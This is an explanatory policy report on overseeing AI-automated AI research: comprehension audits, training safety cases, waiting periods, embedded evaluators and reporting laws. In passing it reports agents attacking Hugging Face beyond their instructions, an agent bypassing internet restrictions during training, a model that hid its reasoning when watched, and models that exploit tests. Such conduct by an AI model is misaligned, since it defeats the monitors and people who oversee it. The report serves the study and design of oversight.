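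Monitoring can catch an agent that breaks a rule, but a company also needs to know whether its researchers still understand what they are building. People can hardly give meaningful approval to work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts would question staff about their work and development would stop if nobody could explain it.

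Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of work with a common purpose, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, no matter how much of the work AI did.

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, work inside it for months, and know as much about the field as the people they question. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in review comments. They study the code, the experimental records and the history of decisions without telling the team. The team gets short notice of the meeting where the auditors will question them, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.

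The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must thoroughly understand how they designed the contribution, how the code behaves and fails, and why they made each important choice. They also need a good working knowledge of the findings and how they analysed the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does internally, since researchers often can't. Team members can divide this knowledge between them, as long as someone can answer questions on each important point. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it.

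A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap fails the team. It must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the company fails to hold the meeting in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

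The number of audits depends on how widespread a problem they should detect. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail and auditors choose $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, 45 audits have a 90% chance. Auditing a small sample can therefore reveal a general loss of understanding, but it is unlikely to find a single bad contribution among thousands.

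Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and about 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. For a company that spends billions on research, the money matters less than the supply of qualified people, because few work outside the companies.

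No company has tried the method. The decline in review comments suggests that there is a problem, but not that the method would solve it. The strongest support comes from older experiments, in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. The proposed pilot would show whether auditors agree with each other and whether the schedule is practical. If the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy. A company could find out by also testing a few capable engineers who had read only an AI summary of a contribution, because the questions would be too easy if those engineers passed.

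Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to fail it. Even a team that fully understands its design can miss a fault that an agent has hidden well. Comprehension audits therefore supplement monitoring and code review, and a company whose teams pass should not cut either.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation eventually to become a full safety case, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star", so the immediate requirement is weaker than the term "safety case" suggests.

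Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but engineers understand how a reactor's parts behave far better than anyone understands a new model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training, rather than after the model has started doing research inside the company.

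The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. Agents and people would both check the training data, and graders would penalise models that exploit the test environment. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which they stop. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that learns to please a reader may stop writing down what it intends. Staff would use versions of the model from the run itself to look for ways out of its isolated environment. They would store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Live monitoring would alert a person and automatically pause a run before it led to harm.

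A safety case has to connect these in an argument. For example, a company might claim that another two weeks of training will not lead to serious harm outside its own computers. It would support this by arguing that the rewards rarely encourage cheating, that the model could not escape if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it if it did. Each point needs its own evidence, such as a sample of highly rewarded answers, the results of escape attempts, and the share of planted violations that the monitors caught. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest point without reading a trillion tokens.

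Safeguards may fail together. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping and the monitors miss 10% of escapes. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1%. If the fault that lets the model out also disconnects the monitors, the chance is 1%. A safety case should therefore explain why one fault would not defeat several safeguards at once.

OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company, where the model may do research on its successor. OpenAI resumed its paused frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. That month, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV. A company's own tests are therefore a weak basis for claiming that a model can't escape.

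By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It also tests how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which partly addresses Lermen's worry about unreadable models. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to OpenAI, so there is still no outsider with the power to reject a safety case.

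### A rule that tightens as research speeds up

OpenAI already applies stricter rules to more capable models. In August 2026 it required its strictest security for all work with its Astra models, because they might have critical hacking ability, and it kept many workloads paused until they met the standard. But a company could double its pace of research without any model reaching a threshold for stricter rules, and its reviewers would still fall behind. The illustrative rule below, which is not any company's policy, instead ties the requirements to the measured acceleration of research.

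| Acceleration (top of the estimated range) | Random comprehension audits per quarter | Planted faults that reviewers and monitors must catch | Before a large training run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 9 | 70% | Internal safety review |
| 1.5 to 3 | 22 | 85% | Safety case, checked by staff outside the project |
| Above 3 | 45 | 95% | Safety case, checked by outsiders who can stop the run |

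The number of audits gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 25%, 10% or 5% of contributions would fail. The other figures are invented, and a company would have to adjust them with experience.

The rule uses the top of the range because estimates are uncertain. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic would put the company in the middle row, whichever value in the interval is correct. The rule also gives developers a reason to share better data, since a narrower range could spare them stricter requirements. A company that produced no estimate for a quarter would move up a row.

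The rule should move a company up a row whenever the amount of AI-generated work per hour of human review doubles, as well as when progress accelerates, because the amount of work to review can grow much faster than the pace of progress, as it did at Anthropic. A company that could not find enough auditors or catch enough planted faults would have to delay its next large training run until it could.

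## Waiting periods and limits on the pace of development

A company can delay a training run to give its reviewers time to catch up before the next model exists. It can also train the model on schedule and then wait before using it for AI research. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable until a fixed time after training.

Anthropic adopted a waiting period in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for frontier AI companies and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety and security work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes these steps as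 experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every company at or near the frontier. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The proposal is meant to separate ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period doesn't require a list of acceptable uses. AI systems could still do the same research, but only after people have had time to study them.

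### The case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) had already argued for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents, in the attack on Hugging Face, had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

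Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not propose halting training. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei also suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as a subject for international talks.

People have called for slowdowns since at least 2023, but Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Today's models do show such behaviour. He writes that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, and they spent it on alignment, the risk could fall greatly.

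### How much a fixed wait slows progress

Suppose a company needs $T$ days of research to produce each generation of models, and that all of this research waits until the newest model is available. If the waiting period lasts $w$ days, the number of generations in a year is

$$N = \frac{365}{T+w}$$

The table gives the result for several research speeds.

| Research time per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
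|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

If a company produces a generation every four months, a 14-day wait slows it by about a tenth, and a 90-day wait slows it by a little over 40%. If research speeds up to a generation a month, the 90-day wait slows the company by 75%. Under these assumptions, a company with a 90-day wait cannot produce more than about four generations a year, even if the research itself takes no time. Amodei compares the rule to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait slows development by a larger share as research accelerates, so nobody has to measure the acceleration first.

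Research would not stop during the wait, because people and older models would keep working. Suppose the previous model does research at 80% of the new model's speed (an invented figure). In a 90-day wait, it does what the new model would do in 72 days, so the company loses 18 days. A four-month cycle then takes 138 days, compared with 210 if research stopped, and the company produces 2.6 generations a year instead of 1.7.

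With a 30-day cycle, the company could finish the next model before the wait on the current one ended, so it would do its research with models at least 90 days old. If each generation again works at 80% of the speed of the next, a cycle takes about 46 days, and the company still produces about eight generations a year, far more than the three that the simple calculation suggests. The wait still has more effect as research speeds up, because this is a loss of about a third of the original pace, compared with about an eighth for the four-month cycle.

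Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay using a more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new AI model has to wait, but work done by older models offsets much of the lost time.

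Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Using the 14-day rule throughout would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, since both use the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

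Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with a hand calculation. If six more generations led to an uncontrollable system and all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate for a danger of that size.

All of these figures are far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay when the waiting period is 14 days, but only 2.1 when it is 60 days. If the ratio stayed near 2, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. The agency's power to extend the period therefore matters more than whether the law initially sets it at 60 or 90 days.

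### What should happen during the wait

Besides slowing development, the wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). To do this well, staff could focus on how a faulty model might damage its successor. They could repeat their sabotage tests with the new model, and check whether it grades a copy of itself too generously and whether monitors designed for the previous model still catch the new one's violations.

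An eight-week review would fit into a 60-day wait with four days to spare. In a 14-day wait, staff could run the most urgent tests but would have little time to fix any problems they found. The wait also ends on a set date whatever the tests show, so if staff discover a serious fault on day 13, the waiting period alone does not prevent the company from using the model on day 15. A safer rule would set a minimum wait and require a person's approval at the end.

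More time for testing helps only if the tests can show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another month of the same tests would probably not have changed their conclusion. They needed better tests, which could take longer to develop than any waiting period now under discussion.

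AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then probably release a model to the public before using it for their own research, so the rest of society could learn about its abilities first. The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research could do so. People who doubt that research will accelerate much might accept such a rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

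### Caps on progress and halts to training

A government could instead cap how much a company's best model may improve in a given period, for example at 10 points a year on an index such as Epoch AI's. This would limit progress from every source, including human insight and older models, which a waiting period does not restrict. But the cap would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily dispute or manipulate. METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on one assumption about task difficulty, and a company near the limit would argue for whichever assumption kept it under the cap. The AI Futures Project also warns that a company might train its models to do badly on the tests, though auditors could probably detect this. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has finished training, so the regulator might have to forbid the use of a model that a company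 had already trained.

A related rule in Amodei's proposed law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A company's pace would then depend on how quickly it could show that it was safe. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which auditors can measure more easily than risk. In an example from the AI Futures Project, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

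Stopping training altogether would slow progress most. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using today's products, because a halt would affect only the development of stronger models. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a temporary halt by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Even then, companies might generate training data in advance, and their staff could still find more efficient ways to run models, so some progress would carry over when training resumed.

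A halt also needs conditions for starting and ending it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer pause certain research whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers, once notified, pause related work. They would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. This gives the pause a clear purpose, but it relies on tests that can show when the danger has passed. *AI breakout time* (2026) raises the question of whether to freeze every company at its current level or let the others catch up with the leader. Freezing them would protect the leader's commercial advantage, while letting the others catch up would give more companies the most dangerous abilities.

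Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were wrong. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, and a slow resumption only if those fail. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, whereas Amodei seems to think that much less would be enough. A waiting period of a few months would be far too short if Lifland is right about the time required, but a longer version of Amodei's own proposal might be enough if Amodei is right.

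### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, but the letter showed that concern about the pace was widespread inside the companies.

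OpenAI stopped some of its training soon afterwards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had put reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on hold for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). 80,000 Hours considers this the kind of expensive decision that AI companies almost never make.

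By 25 September, OpenAI had paused again, this time stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Both pauses followed specific dangers, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each one.

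Anthropic says its delay had no such trigger. It postponed the start of pretraining, the stage in which the network learns to predict text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had moved from capability teams to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow.

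The delay probably did little to slow progress. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the later run can use whatever its researchers discover. The delay will therefore be worthwhile mainly if the staff who changed jobs make the next model safer or harder to steal.

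Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from some dangers but does not slow automated research, because the company can still use unreleased models internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk made a similar distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities.

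### Can outsiders check a waiting period?

Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin. It raises the same problem with the 14-day rule, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will check the dates or record which jobs used the new model.

Anthropic's October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission is some evidence of the pretraining delay. In it, the company disclosed that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. To make the waiting period checkable too, the company could withhold the new model from capability teams' accounts and keep logs that nobody can alter. Embedded evaluators could compare those logs with the date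 training ended.

They would also need a precise definition of that date. A company might start the waiting period after the main training run and keep improving the model in the meantime, so the period should restart after any substantial change. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves another gap, because a company could release ten small improvements internally and claim that none was significant. An evaluator should compare each version with the last one that completed a full waiting period, just as reviewers need to add up small changes to training data.

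Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, which is often hard to distinguish from capability work. If staff use a new model to write tests that catch reward hacking in coding tasks, the tests make the next model more honest, but they also give it a better training signal, so it becomes a better programmer. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities and thinks a regulator would find them very hard to separate. It suggests making companies publish their safety research. Competitors could then copy the results, so companies would have much less reason to disguise capability work as safety work. A regulator could also abolish the exemption for safety work, but safety researchers would then have to study the newest model without its help.

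### Competitors and regulators

Other companies have not agreed to wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement calling for limits on superintelligence, but Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that alone adopted a 60-day wait could easily fall behind if it lost the four months that Gould and Bostock estimate.

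Häggström thinks a company should accept this loss. He argues that if its work might destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier pulls the others towards safer practices, and has more influence when it leads. They disagree about whether a safety-minded leader makes the industry safer or mainly makes it faster. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a poor test of this because the company gives up so little by following it. A law that applied to every American company would largely remove the problem among those companies, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

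An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On those figures, the United States could wait 60 to 90 days without losing its lead. These are rough estimates from a group that favours slowing down. They also depend on Washington speeding up again if China came close, which might be difficult once a law was in force.

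Some critics worry more about the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to help write the rules and use them to keep smaller ones out. Most small firms would be exempt, since the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, but a small firm about to reach the frontier would have to pay the same costs as Anthropic with much less money.

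A fixed wait is harder to abuse than a rule based on judgements of risk. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for limits on computing power, which apply equally to every company and give officials no easy way to punish one they dislike. A 90-day wait has the same advantage, but an agency with the power to extend it could keep one company waiting for a year and let its rival proceed. To make this harder, the law could require any extension to cover all models of similar ability, come with published reasons and a right of appeal, and lapse unless the agency renewed it.

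These restrictions would also make it harder for the agency to act quickly on secret evidence about a single dangerous model. For such cases, Amodei proposes a separate government power to block a release or an internal deployment through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland expects those decisions to be contested whatever the process, because risk assessment is still so immature, but he would rather the government make them than let companies judge their own work.

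## Outside evaluators, reporting duties and law

A company uses its strongest models before anyone outside knows what they can do, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it follows its own rules on AI research. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, gives it to its researchers in April and releases it in September. For those five months, only the company knows whether people still approved the large training runs and whether the model helped build its successor. If the company never releases the model, the public may not learn that it exists.

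Outsiders can learn about an AI company's internal work sooner if the company gives evaluators access or a law requires it to report on that work. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given evaluators access, on different terms, and California had a reporting law in force. These arrangements give outsiders more information but little power to stop the work.

### A call for governments to prepare

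*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, mainly argues that governments should prepare for one. Its 22 authors think AI systems could enlarge the research workforce fast enough to overcome the obstacles that normally slow research. Under full automation, even today's efficiency gains would expand that workforce 100-fold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

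The evidence on whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion is preliminary and sometimes mixed. The limited data suggest they can't if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. Small tests may reveal little about large models, though researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones. Internet data may also grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because software checks the answers quickly, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow laboratory work. There are no good data on which research tasks will resist automation.

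Chan and colleagues worry that human control would weaken and that society would have too little time to adapt. AI could speed up an attack more than the defence. A virus, for example, spreads by itself, but people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine. They also fear that a state or company with far better AI could escape the courts, legislatures and rivals that now limit its power.

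Their first recommendation is visibility. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors.

| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Is an explosion likely? | How far computing power, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks hold back research; how spending divides between staff, experiments and AI agents |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI produces; the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency |
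| Do people still have control? | How the company decides to widen internal use; where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions; who oversees it; incidents with internal systems |

The spending figures would help economists estimate the returns to research, the quantity $r$ in the growth model.

The second group of recommendations covers ways to constrain an explosion. Governments could require safeguards before a company expands automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could have companies run some systems only on isolated networks, and work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. Countries could share incident reports and develop ways to verify a future agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

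The last group prepares for the effects, and includes emergency plans, limits on governments' own use of AI, and medical defences against engineered diseases. These can take years to put in place, so work on them has to begin before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen.

Most of these are options to consider, and the paper doesn't give a level of automation at which a government should act. The case for government visibility is the easiest to accept. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would have few downsides even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They too put more government visibility first, so a reporting duty has support from people who disagree about what to do with the reports.

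### What an embedded evaluator needs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its staff and data. Earlier outside reviews were often much shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. According to Greenblatt, the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

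Suppose an evaluator wants to check that a person approves every large training run. She takes the list of runs from the computing cluster's own records, because a list the company prepared might omit some. She picks ten runs, finds out who approved each one and what evidence that person had, and then interviews the approvers without their managers present. If the company chooses the interviewees, she may meet only the careful ones. If it can veto her report, it can keep a bad result from the public.

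Outside evaluators need to be independent of the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so evaluators still face pressure to stay on good terms with the companies.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that evaluators can halt a training run.

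### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. This arrangement is separate from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which began in August.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. METR keeps this team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

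Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, an evaluator in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers studies a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons under those terms.

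OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

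Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI limited the team's work.

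OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects which employees Apollo may interview. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about the company would probably not come forward under those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack.

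OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

That seems right. Narrow access can still produce a good answer to a narrow question, and Apollo's four questions are important. But none of the tasks ITPro describes covers how fast OpenAI's research is accelerating, or which research decisions people still make. METR has broad enough access at Anthropic that it could plausibly look into both.

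### What present law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

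SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that disabled a monitor during a research project might therefore qualify, but a doubling of research speed would not. Developers also don't have to report what share of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify which indicators to report.

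SB 53 is stricter than a pure transparency law in that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company's framework included a waiting period or a list of decisions reserved for people, the state could enforce it, at least until the company published a revised version. Promises in a company's other policies may not be enforceable. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives for Anthropic's share sale.

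New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the act, like SB 53, makes developers publish a safety framework and an account of each frontier model's capabilities and risks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the same document, Anthropic proposed that the law also require regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

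The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a violation could cost far more than in California.

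Even the reporting duty is open to dispute. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system, but the duty falls on developers of models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on this wording would risk defeating the duty's purpose, and that EU courts also consider context and aims. Until a court decides, a company could argue that an agent's escape during a training run involved a model but not yet a system.

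### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

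The accord may have had some effect anyway, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators. It could also lower expectations. OpenAI linked its programme to the accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A company can plausibly satisfy the accord with a narrow outside assessment that gives evaluators much less than employee-like access.

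### Amodei's proposed law

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would reach further into internal research. It has four principles apart from the waiting period. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. According to Hot Air, they would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share the most sensitive material with only evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as loss of control and would try to break the protections around the company's research secrets. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory, alongside the safety thresholds and blocking powers already described.

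Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. Quartz (2026) reports that it covered models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and listed AI-accelerated AI development among four catastrophic risks. The Decoder describes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company could no longer choose the most lenient one.

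A hostile opinion piece in Hot Air argues that the likely auditors come from a small movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but few people have the necessary expertise and many of them know each other. A regulator could require evaluators to disclose such ties and pair them with auditors from other fields, though those auditors would need time to learn the subject.

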